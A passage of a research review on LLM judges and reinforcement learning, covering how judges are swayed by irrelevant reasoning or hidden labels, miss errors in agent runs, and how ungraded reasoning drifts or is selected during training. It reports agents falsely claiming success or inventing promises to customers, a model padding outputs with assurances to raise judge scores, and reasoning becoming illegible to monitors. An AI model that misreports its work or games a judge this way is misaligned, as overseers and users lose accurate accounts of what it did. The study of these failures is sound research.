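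Tu and colleagues then altered the traces without changing the answers. They inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the start of the trace, and to 39.2% when they came at the end. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1.0% of answers with the sentences at the start, although 44.8% of the answers were correct. Making some of the sentences false usually lowered acceptance further, but making more of them false did not reliably lower it more.

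The reasoning affected the verdict even though the judges were not asked to assess it. Training with such a judge would therefore optimize the trace to be convincing. But these judges had to answer immediately. A judge that works through the problem first may be harder to mislead.

### Reading a step and checking it

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested whether judges notice a logical error in an otherwise intact solution, which Xu and colleagues had not tried with reward models. They started with 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems in which human annotators had marked every step as correct. A language model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it was still plausible on its own but no longer followed from the earlier steps, for example by reversing a comparison, swapping two quantities or misapplying a rule.

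In the easier test, the judge saw the solution up to and including the altered step and had to say whether that step followed. In the harder one, it saw the whole solution and had to find the first faulty step, if there was one. Mittal and Arike also ran both tests on the original solutions to count false alarms.

| Judge | Single step: errors noticed | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: errors noticed | Whole solution: false alarms | Whole solution: exact step found |
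|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

When the prompt pointed to one step, the judges usually caught the error. When given a whole solution, they reported errors in about nine out of ten altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of the correct ones. Much of the apparent detection was therefore a general tendency to report errors in long solutions, whether or not they contained any.

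Mittal and Arike examined which altered steps o4-mini missed in the easier test. It caught 93% to 95% of steps in which only a number or an operator had changed, and 81% of moderately reworded steps. The steps it missed had fewer mathematical symbols and more procedural phrases such as "let" and "substitute". Its explanations for those misses tended to describe the step as valid or claim that it "directly follows". A judge can compare numbers and symbols with earlier lines, and without them it seems to rely on whether the step sounds right.

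Missing steps were harder for the judges to notice than altered ones. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, then asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. The average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could see the original solution and the list of deleted steps, though this reference rating also comes from a model.

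A judge can therefore respond to a rationale without checking it. These judges were prompted specifically to look for errors or gaps, so a judge told only to grade the response may well check less. Training with such a judge could reward reasoning that merely sounds right.

### What judges of agent runs see

A judge of an agent's run may see the tool calls and their results, or only the final report. Mohammadi varied both what a judge saw and what it had to assess, using a simulated customer-support desk where an agent handles refund requests. A script produced correct runs, and Mohammadi introduced one fault at a time into copies of them.

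Four kinds of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged: looking up the order again instead of reading the refund policy, requesting the policy for an invented product, skipping the eligibility check, and refunding the wrong amount. Another kind added an invented promise to the end of the reply. The judge was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In the table, detection is the percentage of faulty runs the judge flagged minus the percentage of the original, correct runs it flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

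| Judge sees | Judge's task | Correct runs flagged | Detection of faults in the steps | Detection of invented promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Assess the reply | 23% | 0 | 14 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −1 | 18 |
| All steps and the reply | Assess the reply | 0% | 69 | 26 |
| All steps and the reply | Check each step | 0% | 100 | 18 |

The zero in the first row was inevitable because the judge received the same text for the faulty run and the correct one. In an earlier run, the reply-only judge flagged between 34% and 76% of each kind of step fault, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. Without the originals for comparison, those rates could easily have been mistaken for partial detection. With the same prompt on a newer version of the software that ran the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26%.

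The judge in the third row was asked to assess the reply, but it also saw the steps and penalised many of the faults in them. It flagged all 100 runs with a skipped check or a wrong amount, including 25 in which the reply described the refund accurately. It also flagged 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product, but only 6 of the 50 redundant order lookups. Training with this judge would put strong pressure on some tool calls and very little on others, although the instruction covered none of them.

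These figures come from one fairly small model in one simulated setting, and each run had a single artificial fault. When given the step-checking prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 397 of 400 runs, including correct ones.

Other studies suggest that showing a judge the steps may not be enough. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judges, using different prompts, on whether a customer-service agent that claimed success had really succeeded. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best judge scored 0.640 when the prompt left out the agent's closing message and 0.632 when it included the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a long series of tool calls as a sign of completion, whether or not the calls had changed anything.

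The evidence also has to be in what the judge reads. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), when the measure of success lay outside the transcript, a judge accepted 40% of the changes that made the agent's work worse. On another task, where the transcript was enough to verify success, it rejected unproductive edits.

Li ran a randomised experiment to test how an agent's final message affects judges. Three judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, decided whether code changes fixed reported software problems. For 2,100 changes from 21 agent configurations, each judge scored the code alone, the code with the agent's own final message, and the code with the same agent's message about a different problem. The agent's own message changed the acceptance of failed changes by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, none of which is distinguishable from zero. Li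 had expected an increase, and the intervals include increases of up to about 3.5 points.

On average, then, the final message had almost no effect on these judges under this prompt. That may not hold for other tasks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts the results of tool calls, raised its judge scores by adding assurances of success to its predictions without making them more accurate. An assurance may be harder for a judge to discount when assessing predicted text than when comparing code with a problem description.

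### Stated reasons and actual causes

A judge can discuss a reply without catching what is wrong with it, as happened with the invented promises in Mohammadi's experiment. In the earlier run, the step-checking judge missed 41 of the 50 promises. By a keyword search, at least 39 of its explanations in those cases discussed the reply, and at least 11 named the invented content and accepted it. In one case, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge went through all six steps and concluded, with a confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure.

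A judge's reasons can also leave out something that changed the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and to explain each choice briefly. The researchers added a sentence that gave each text a date (1950 or 2025) or a source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown), then swapped the labels and asked again.

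When comparing answers to questions, GPT-4o chose the first response in 72% of pairs when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and in 42% when the labels were swapped, a verdict shift rate of 30 points. Gemini's rate was 16 points. For stories, the rate was 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Source labels also affected the models' choices. Labelling an answer as an expert's, with the other's source unknown, shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points, and labelling a story as human-written rather than machine-written shifted Gemini's by 22.

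No explanation from either judge, in any condition, mentioned a label. The judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

Some of the smaller shifts, of 3 to 7 points, could be chance with only 100 pairs. But the labels may have changed more verdicts than the figures suggest. Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip but calculate it as a difference between two selection rates, so flips in opposite directions cancel. The labels are arguably somewhat relevant, since a factual answer from 1950 may be out of date. Even so, a judge that used the date for that reason could have included that in its explanation, and the explanations gave no sign that the date mattered.

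Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for the same problem in judgments of summaries. They showed judges true, false or uninformative source labels, and also measured how much the explanation changed when the verdict did not. Both rankings and explanations followed the labels to a substantial degree. The effect was weaker when the judge first had to write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and then score from those notes alone.

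A judge's stated reasons are still useful for deciding what to ablate. In a set of customer-service conversations, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had succeeded according to the benchmark, which checks the final state of a database. Li searched GPT-6 Sol's explanations and found that 31.7% cited a rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. That rule doesn't affect the benchmark's reward, and Claude had broken it in every conversation.

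That is a plausible but incomplete account of why the judge was so harsh on Claude. GPT-4o broke the same rule in 43% of its successful retail conversations, yet the judge never mentioned the rule in its 236 explanations for rejecting successful GPT-4o conversations across the whole set. The explanations can't show how much the rule contributed to the verdicts. Measuring that would require an ablation, such as deleting the rule from the judge's prompt and rerunning the judge on the same conversations.

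## The view that ungraded text is free to drift

Ablation can show which components affect a score, but not what training does to the others. One view is that training leaves them free to change. If the reward depends only on the answer, a model can change its reasoning in any way that leaves its answers just as good, and over a long training run it may end up writing text that people can't follow.

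Sullivan and Koller (2026) make the strongest case for this view in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They analyze reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) that uses an outcome reward for the correct final answer. Their main worry is safety, since nobody can monitor unreadable reasoning.

### Agents that drifted away from English

The problem is older than reasoning models. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained two networks to play a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener guesses which one. Both get a positive reward if the listener is right and a negative one if it is wrong. The listener reads the message, so the message affects the reward, but neither network is rewarded for good English itself.

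The speaker began as a model that wrote ordinary English captions. After training on the game's reward, it produced messages that kept repeating the last word, such as "it is camping camping". On difficult pairs of pictures, the listener it had trained with picked the right picture 82% of the time. People picked the right picture only 62% of the time from its messages, compared with 78% from the original captions. A KL penalty reduced the damage but did not remove it.

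Lazaridou and colleagues call the loss of grammar structural drift. In semantic drift, words stop fitting the picture, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the message is fluent and true, but the two networks use it differently from people. The researchers found pragmatic drift even when the speaker could only choose among captions written by people. For example, the message "Mike has a hat" was true of both pictures, yet the listener chose the correct one. When training could adjust more parts of the two networks, their joint success rose from 88% to 96%, while people's success with the same speaker fell from 92% to 88%. Readable text can therefore drift in ways that a fluency check would miss.

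### A definition and three theorems

Sullivan and Koller treat human writing as a probability distribution *P* over reasoning traces *z* and answers *y* for each prompt *x*. They define the language drift of a model *π* as its average KL divergence from that distribution:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\Big].$$

This measures how far the model's writing is from human writing, not how much it has changed since the start of training. The distance becomes large when the model almost never writes something that people do write.

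The theorems define training very loosely. An outcome-reward run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. A supervised fine-tuning run is any sequence whose cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts the example data, never rises. Neither definition mentions gradients or limits the size of a step.

**Outcome rewards permit unlimited drift.** From any starting model, some outcome-reward run ends as far from human writing as one likes:

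$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n)=\infty.$$

The proof uses a hypothetical model that responds to each prompt with the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. It mixes this model with the starting model, giving the hypothetical model a weight of one half, then two thirds, then three quarters, and so on. The expected reward never falls, because the hypothetical model always gives the best answer. The probability of every other trace shrinks towards zero, so the divergence grows without limit.

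**Supervised fine-tuning limits drift.** For any starting model and any distribution *D* of example data, there is a finite number *γ* that no fine-tuning run can exceed:

$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n)\le\gamma<\infty.$$

Cross-entropy is the data's entropy, which is constant, plus the model's divergence from the data. Since the cross-entropy can't rise above its starting value, neither can the divergence, so the model can't come to assign the example text a probability near zero. The data are also a fixed distance from human writing. Sullivan and Koller use these two facts to derive a finite limit on the model's distance from human writing, assuming that *D* gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

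**A limit on drift lowers the best attainable reward.** If *R* is the expected reward, then for every limit *ε* there is a looser limit *δ* that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}R(\pi)>\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\varepsilon}R(\pi).$$

The model with the highest possible reward always gives the best answer. Its drift is infinite because it never gives the other answers that people sometimes give. Mixing a little of this ideal model into the best model within the limit *ε* produces a model that earns more reward. The new model must lie outside the limit, since otherwise the original would not have been the best one within it. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may have to accept more drift as they push models to solve harder problems.

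### What the proofs leave open

Outcome rewards permit drift but don't necessarily cause it, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. Ordinary training would be very unlikely to follow the run in their proof, because GRPO reinforces outputs that the model has sampled, and the model would almost never sample the trace that people are least likely to write.

Text can also stay legible when drift is infinite. The proof needs the model to settle on a single trace, and that trace can be the one people are most likely to write. Suppose people use two good explanations equally often, and the model uses the first one 99.9% of the time. Its language drift is about 2.8, and the drift rises without limit as the model uses the second explanation less, even though people would write either one.

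Drift in supervised fine-tuning is limited, but the limit may be very large. It depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the fine-tuning data. The theorem is consistent with the fact that a model trained on strange examples will write strangely.

The theorem about reward does not require the reasoning to change. Suppose people give the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 in 80% of cases and 324 in the rest, whatever reasoning they write first. A model copies their reasoning exactly but answers 330 more often. If 330 is always correct, the model's reward and language drift are as follows.

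| Expected reward | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 0.80 (same as people) | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 |
| 0.999 | 0.88 |
| 0.999999 | 2.26 |

The drift comes entirely from the answers. Most of the useful gain in reward comes early, after which drift keeps growing for almost no benefit. The theorem guarantees that more drift allows more reward, but not that the extra reward is worth having. Sullivan and Koller say they have not established how much drift a practical gain requires, which probably depends on the task.

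They reply that on a problem people can't solve, human reasoning leads to wrong answers. A model that wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right answer would have changed what the reasoning meant, much like the speaker and listener with "Mike has a hat". This is fair for problems nobody can solve. But if people sometimes reason their way to the right answer, a model can earn more reward by writing the successful traces more often. Its language drift then goes up, although its reasoning may be as clear as before, or clearer.

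### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Sullivan and Koller's own hypothesis is narrower than the theorems. If a model can already do a task, training only has to bring out that ability, so the model's language should change little. If the task is new to the model, training has to find new behaviour, which may bring new ways of writing.

They tested this on GSM8K with three models that had only been pre-trained (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B). They trained each model with an outcome reward, using a variant of GRPO called DAPO, and separately with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. They ran each combination with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

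The untrained models often answered the question, then invented further questions and answered those too. Because the checker graded only the last answer, a model could gain a lot of reward just by learning to stop. Sullivan and Koller therefore also counted cases where the first of several answers was correct. They estimate that learning to stop accounts for about two thirds of Qwen's improvement. Llama and Gemma could solve few of the problems before training, so the task was new to them.

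Human writing as a whole has no known probability distribution, so the researchers measured legibility instead. They cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and showed each fragment to three small chat models without the question. These readers had to guess the trained model's answer, whether or not it was correct. In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training.

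The legibility columns in the table compare outcome-reward training with supervised fine-tuning at checkpoints matched for accuracy. Each value is the area under the curve of the difference between the two, and a negative value means that traces were harder to follow after outcome-reward training.

| Model | Correct before training (first answer / last answer) | Correct after outcome-reward training | Correct after supervised fine-tuning | Legibility difference, chat models reading | Legibility difference, other runs reading |
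|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% / 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 2% / 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 41% / 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The results fit the hypothesis. Outcome-reward traces were less legible for the two models that had to learn the task, and about equally legible for the one that mostly had to learn to stop. Each run's best checkpoint showed the same pattern. Llama and Gemma models trained with an outcome reward also had more trouble reading each other's traces than their fine-tuned counterparts did, and Sullivan and Koller conclude from this that separate runs drift in different directions. If they are right, a second model trained on the same data might not be a reliable monitor of the first.

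The evidence is thin, though. It comes from one dataset, which was familiar to only one of the three models, Qwen, so any other peculiarity of Qwen could explain the contrast. The comparison is also with supervised fine-tuning, not with the models before training. Fine-tuning on worked solutions may have made traces clearer, so outcome-reward training could score worse even if it did not make them less clear.

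Guessing the answer from part of a trace is also an imperfect test of how clear its language is. Llama's outcome-reward traces often restate the problem's facts one by one before calculating anything, so someone who reads only the first half has less to go on, even if every sentence is clear. Some of the writing did get worse. Asked about a groomer who charges $100, one model wrote twice that this was the cost of the dog, though it still reached the right answer. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of this comes close to the gibberish in some frontier models' reasoning.

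The reasoning was also under pressure. Replacing a reasoning trace with one from another question made the original answer less likely for all three models. Features of the trace that affect the answer can affect the reward, so only the remaining features are strictly free to drift.

### How sampling noise moves ungraded text

Even those features can move, because training uses a limited number of samples. In the earlier example of a caveat added one time in five, each output with the caveat pushes it up by 0.6, and each output without it pushes it down by 0.15. Over five outputs, the pushes cancel only if the caveat appears exactly once, which happens 41% of the time. The caveat doesn't appear at all in 33% of cases, for a total push of −0.75, and appears at least twice in the other 26%, for a total of +0.75 or more.

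Later updates don't correct the error, because the expected push is also zero at the caveat's new probability. The errors therefore add up like the steps of a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps.

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, work this out for a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. It can express each of two answers in *M* styles, such as "4" and "four", and the reward ignores the style. If the classifier starts with no preference and each update averages over every possible output, the styles stay exactly equal. With a single sampled output, a correct answer strengthens whichever style it happened to use and weakens the alternatives. These changes average to zero, but their expected squared size is

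$$\eta^2\,P_{\text{correct}}\Big(1-\frac{1}{M}\Big)\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

where *η* is the step size, *P*<sub>correct</sub> the probability of a correct answer and *x* the vector that represents the prompt. Averaging *K* samples divides this by *K*.

In the same classifier, supervised fine-tuning moves the style towards the habits of whoever wrote the examples. So fine-tuning can change style more than reinforcement learning does, even though Sullivan and Koller proved a limit on drift only for fine-tuning. Their theorems compare the most drift each method could produce, while Liang and colleagues track what each update actually does.

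*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this noise to genetic drift, the random changes in how common a gene is in a population. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs per prompt, so halving it takes four times as many outputs.

Small differences that arise by chance can also grow. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) ran GRPO in an artificial setting with three correct outputs that began equally likely. Training ended up favouring one of them, and which one depended on chance. When a model chooses among complete outputs, the expected push on each one is its probability multiplied by the gap between its score and the average score. If correct outputs score 1, wrong outputs score 0, and the only two correct outputs have probabilities of 40% and 20%, the average score is 0.6. The push is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 on the first correct output and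 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 on the second, so the first one's lead grows even though both score the same.

An output that becomes rare may not recover. If it has a probability of 1%, a group of 16 samples will include it only about 15% of the time, and training can't reinforce an output that isn't sampled.

This snowballing doesn't apply to the caveat, which comes after the answer. It might apply to the wording of a reasoning trace, but it's uncertain how strongly, because the artificial setting treats each output as a single choice, while a language model writes one token at a time and uses the same weights for everything. Lochab and colleagues did find that penalising real language models for favouring some correct outputs over others made their correct solutions up to 45% more varied in their equations.

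### Mixed languages and illegible reasoning

Noise and snowballing would explain why Sullivan and Koller's runs diverged from one another, but noise alone poorly explains drift that keeps going in the same direction. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the predecessor of DeepSeek-R1, learned to reason without supervised fine-tuning and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Its reward covered the correctness and format of its outputs but not the language of its reasoning.

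*DeepSeek-R1* describes a test of DeepSeek's remedy, the language-consistency reward, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the traces' language became steadily less consistent during training. With it, consistency stayed stable, math accuracy was about the same, and coding performance fell slightly.

Sullivan and Koller see this loss of accuracy as support for their theorem about reward. The loss is consistent with the theorem, but it is weak support because it was small and appeared on only one of two benchmarks. Any extra reward also gives training a second goal that can compete with accuracy. The mathematics result is at least as informative, because it shows that a developer can stop this kind of drift with little or no loss of accuracy on some tasks. Sullivan and Koller also doubt that mixing languages is always a departure from human writing, since bilingual people do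 it too.

*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found drift in a clearer direction. As GRPO training went on, models' reasoning reverted to the language that had dominated their pre-training, and performance in less common languages collapsed. Training may have amplified the dominant language's early lead. Or models may reason better in that language, in which case the reward was indirectly selecting for it.

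A commenter on the forum post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes an odd phrase from a trace by OpenAI's o3, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient code, since it repeats a word, and suggests that o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. That is plausible, but we can't tell the cause from the phrase alone.

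Jose (2025) looked for illegible reasoning more systematically and reported it in several models. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, removing the illegible parts considerably reduced performance, which they take to mean that the text was still useful to the models. If they are right, this counts against the view that such text drifts freely, because text that helps a model reach the right answer is under indirect pressure from the reward.

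A later rerun cast doubt on how much of the illegibility came from training. The post *r1 cot illegibility revisited* describes giving DeepSeek-R1 the same 100 difficult science questions Jose had used, three times each, but through a different hosting company. GPT-4o again rated the traces for illegibility, and the average fell from 4.3 to 2.3. About 20% of the original traces had scored 7 or more, while none of the new ones scored above 5. Accuracy rose slightly, from 36.6% to 40.5%. On the questions that had originally produced the least legible traces, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%.

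Both companies were supposed to be running the same trained model, so the first had probably set it up badly. Jose accepted that this had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but still thought models might find illegible reasoning somewhat useful. The rerun did not repeat the test of removing illegible passages, so it didn't settle whether those passages had helped.

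## The view that success selects ungraded text indirectly

Some ungraded text changes steadily in one direction during training. Sampling noise pushes text in no particular direction, but selection could explain the change. Even if a grader doesn't score a component, outputs that contain it may succeed more often than outputs that don't. Training makes successful outputs more likely, so the component becomes more common, or rarer if outputs that contain it succeed less often.

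### How success changes the frequency of a feature

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derive a rule for this while trying to explain why some models that had learned to call tools often stopped doing so during reinforcement learning. They consider every output *τ* that a model might write in response to one question. Each output has a probability *p*(*τ*) and a score *R*(*τ*), which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. The model's accuracy on the question is *A*.

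In each small step of this idealised training, the model moves to the mix of outputs with the best trade-off between a high average score and a small KL divergence from its current mix. The solution multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, slightly above 1, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. As the steps get smaller, this becomes

$$\frac{dp(\tau)}{dt}=\big(R(\tau)-A\big)\,p(\tau).$$

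Let *I* be the share of outputs that use a tool, *C* the success rate of those outputs, and *D* the success rate of the rest. Adding up the equation over all tool-using outputs gives *dI*/*dt* = *I*(*C* − *A*). Overall accuracy is *A* = *IC* + (1 − *I*)*D*, so *C* − *A* equals (1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*), and

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=I(1-I)(C-D).$$

The same rule holds for any feature that an output either has or lacks, such as a citation, a plan or a turn of phrase, because the derivation doesn't depend on the feature being a tool call. It holds whether or not the grader reads the feature.

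Suppose a grader ignores citations, 30% of outputs have them, and the success rate is 70% with citations and 50% without. The frequency of citations then rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042, which is the share of outputs with citations times the share without times the difference in success rates. Of 100 outputs, 30 have citations, and 21 of those succeed. The overall success rate is 56%, so 30 typical outputs would include 16.8 successes. The outputs with citations have 4.2 more, which is 0.042 for each of the 100 outputs.

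If the success rate were 50% with citations and 70% without, the rate of change would be −0.042 and citations would become rarer. If the success rate were 60% either way, the pressure would be zero.

Selection also stops eventually. Training favours correct outputs with or without citations, so *C* and *D* both rise towards 100% and the gap between them closes. In the first example, the share of outputs with citations levels off at 37.5%, which was their share of the correct outputs at the start (21 out of 56).

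### What the derivation leaves out

Hu and colleagues say that their update is not an exact reformulation of GRPO. It has no sampling noise, and its KL term uses the current model instead of a fixed reference model. It also lets the probability of each complete output change independently, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every output.

The rule is more reliable for the direction of change than for its speed. The same expression appeared earlier for the search call, where it gave the push on the log-odds of searching rather than the change in its frequency. If a model adjusts a single yes-or-no choice by ordinary gradient ascent, the frequency changes by that push times another factor of *I*(1 − *I*). In the citation example, this lowers the rate from 0.042 to about 0.009. Very rare and nearly universal features therefore change even more slowly than the rule implies.

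The restriction to one question also matters when interpreting training logs. Suppose a model always cites sources on easy questions and never on hard ones. Over the whole dataset, outputs with citations succeed more often, but no single question has outputs of both kinds to compare, so the rule creates no pressure to cite on any of them. Hu and colleagues give a similar warning about their figures for success with tools, since different models may use tools on different questions.

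Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, prove a version that applies directly to a GRPO group. If a share *I* of the *n* outputs has the feature, the advantages of those outputs add up to

$$\frac{n\,I(1-I)(C-D)}{\sigma},$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores. For the 100 outputs above, dividing by *σ* turns the surplus of 4.2 into about 8.5. The formula is exact for the advantages, but the change in the model also depends on the gradient at each token.

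### Signs of selection in training runs

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, apply the same algebra to the soundness of reasoning. In their version, *C* is the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer and *D* is the chance that flawed reasoning does. As long as *C* is higher, sound reasoning gets a positive average advantage even if no grader evaluates it. They replace "sound" and "flawed" with "long" and "short" to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. They acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer more often.

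In one experiment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with an outcome reward, and an 8-billion-parameter model checked its reasoning several times. Among correct answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the first training steps. After 180 steps, nearly all answers to the easier training questions were correct, but a substantial fraction still contained flawed reasoning.

The selection rule explains why the flaws could persist. If flawed reasoning almost always reaches the right answer, *C* and *D* are both close to 100% and little selects against it. Wen and colleagues expected flawed reasoning to succeed less often as training went on, which would have widened the gap between *C* and *D*. In Hu and colleagues' equations, its success rate rises instead, because training keeps the flawed traces that reach the right answer. The results on easier questions fit the second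 account better. However, both findings depend on the checker, and checkers of this kind often mistake plausible reasoning for correct reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

Selection can also fail to favour something users want. Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent, rewarding it for matching the correct answer and for following the required format. Accuracy improved on all seven question sets, but on one of them, Bamboogle, the share of correct answers that had appeared in a search result fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. They attribute this to the agent often being able to answer from memory. If finding evidence doesn't make the agent more likely to answer correctly, the reward doesn't favour finding it.

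The fall is consistent with that explanation, but averaged over all seven sets, the share rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%. Factors other than memory can also shrink the gap. In the same training run, between 38% and 51% of the tokens in searches up to the first useful result came from outputs that ended in a wrong answer. Training made these useful searches less likely, along with the mistakes that followed them.

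### Why ablation and training pressure can disagree

An ablation measures a component's own effect on the score of one output, but training compares different outputs, which may differ in many ways at once. How a component's frequency changes therefore depends on its association with the score in the model's current samples. When scores are not limited to 0 and 1, *C* and *D* become average scores, and the rule gives the covariance between the component's presence and the score.

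The table shows how the two measures can diverge for citations.

| Situation | Change in score when a citation is deleted | Outputs with citations | Average score with / without | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader ignores citations, but they tend to accompany right answers | 0 | 30% | 0.7 / 0.5 | +0.042 |
| The grader adds 0.1 for a citation, but the model cites mostly when it is likely to be wrong | −0.1 | 30% | 0.5 / 0.6 | −0.021 |
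| The grader takes off 0.5 for a missing citation, and every output has one | −0.5 | 100% | 0.7 / no such outputs | 0 |

In the first situation, someone who relied on the ablation would correctly conclude that citations are ungraded, but might also wrongly expect their frequency to stay the same. In the second, outputs with citations are right 40% of the time and outputs without them 60%. The bonus of 0.1 is too small to offset this difference, so citations become rarer even though the grader rewards them.

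The third grader gives citations a lot of weight, but every output has one, so training can't compare outputs with and without them. If a few outputs later lacked a citation, they would score lower and the pressure would return. A feature that no output has is also under no pressure, however much the grader would reward it.

An ablation result for a given text stays valid as long as the grader doesn't change, but the pressure on a component can change from one update to the next because the model produces different samples.

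### Text that helps and text that comes along

Outputs that contain a given component may succeed more often because the component helps, or because whatever leads the model to write it also leads to right answers. Suppose a model starts half of its outputs with a plan. With a plan, it answers correctly 77% of the time and adds citations 50% of the time. Without one, the figures are 35% and 10%. Overall, 30% of outputs have citations, and the success rate is 70% with them and 50% without, as in the earlier example, even though the citations have no effect on the answer.

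Citations therefore become more common at the same rate of 0.042, but only because the model learns to plan more often. After a plan, it cites sources as often as before. Forcing it to add citations without a plan would not improve its answers.

The rule splits into two parts that separate these cases. Let *s* be everything the model has written before it decides whether to add the component. After *s*, it adds the component with frequency *i*(*s*), the average score is *c*(*s*) with the component and *d*(*s*) without it, and the average over both is *a*(*s*). Then

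$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[i(s)\big(1-i(s)\big)\big(c(s)-d(s)\big)\Big]+\mathrm{Cov}_s\big(i(s),a(s)\big).$$

The first term compares outputs that are identical up to the decision, so it reflects the component's own contribution. The second term is positive when the earlier text that leads to the component also leads to high scores. For citations that merely accompany plans, the first term is zero and the second is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.042. If looking for a source made the model correct its mistakes, the first term would be positive.

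Telling the two apart in a real model requires going back to the same point in the text and letting the model continue differently. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) do this for single tokens in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*. They take a reasoning trace that led to the right answer, replace one token with the model's second choice, and let the model finish. They call the original token a causal pivot if the answer is now wrong, and "non-causal noise" if it is still right.

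That test takes too much compute to run on every token during training, so the researchers also tried a faster one, which blanks out each token and measures how much the model's answer probabilities change. In 500 outputs, the faster test found more of the pivotal tokens than selecting tokens the model was uncertain about. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, giving more credit to influential tokens and less to the others. Average accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 51.3% for ordinary GRPO and 51.1% with random weights on the tokens. The gain from weighting tokens by influence suggests that GRPO's shared multiplier wastes some of its effect on text that accompanies success without contributing to it.

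"Noise" may be too strong a word for the remaining tokens, because this test also misses information that the trace repeats elsewhere.

Whole passages of reasoning can have a large effect on what follows. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting hints into traces to steer models away from an item that they included in over 99% of their ordinary answers. With the hints, two Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was less affected, including the item in about 26% of cases with extreme hints and 44% with plausible ones. This shows that models use what is in their traces, but not that the reasoning they write on their own improves their answers. Yu and colleagues found tasks on which such reasoning hardly affected the answers.

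### Updates that reach other text

In a real model, raising the probability of one token also shifts the probabilities of others, because the weights are shared. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, works out the size of this effect. For a single prompt and a small step *η*, the change in the model's predictions after any text *s* is approximately

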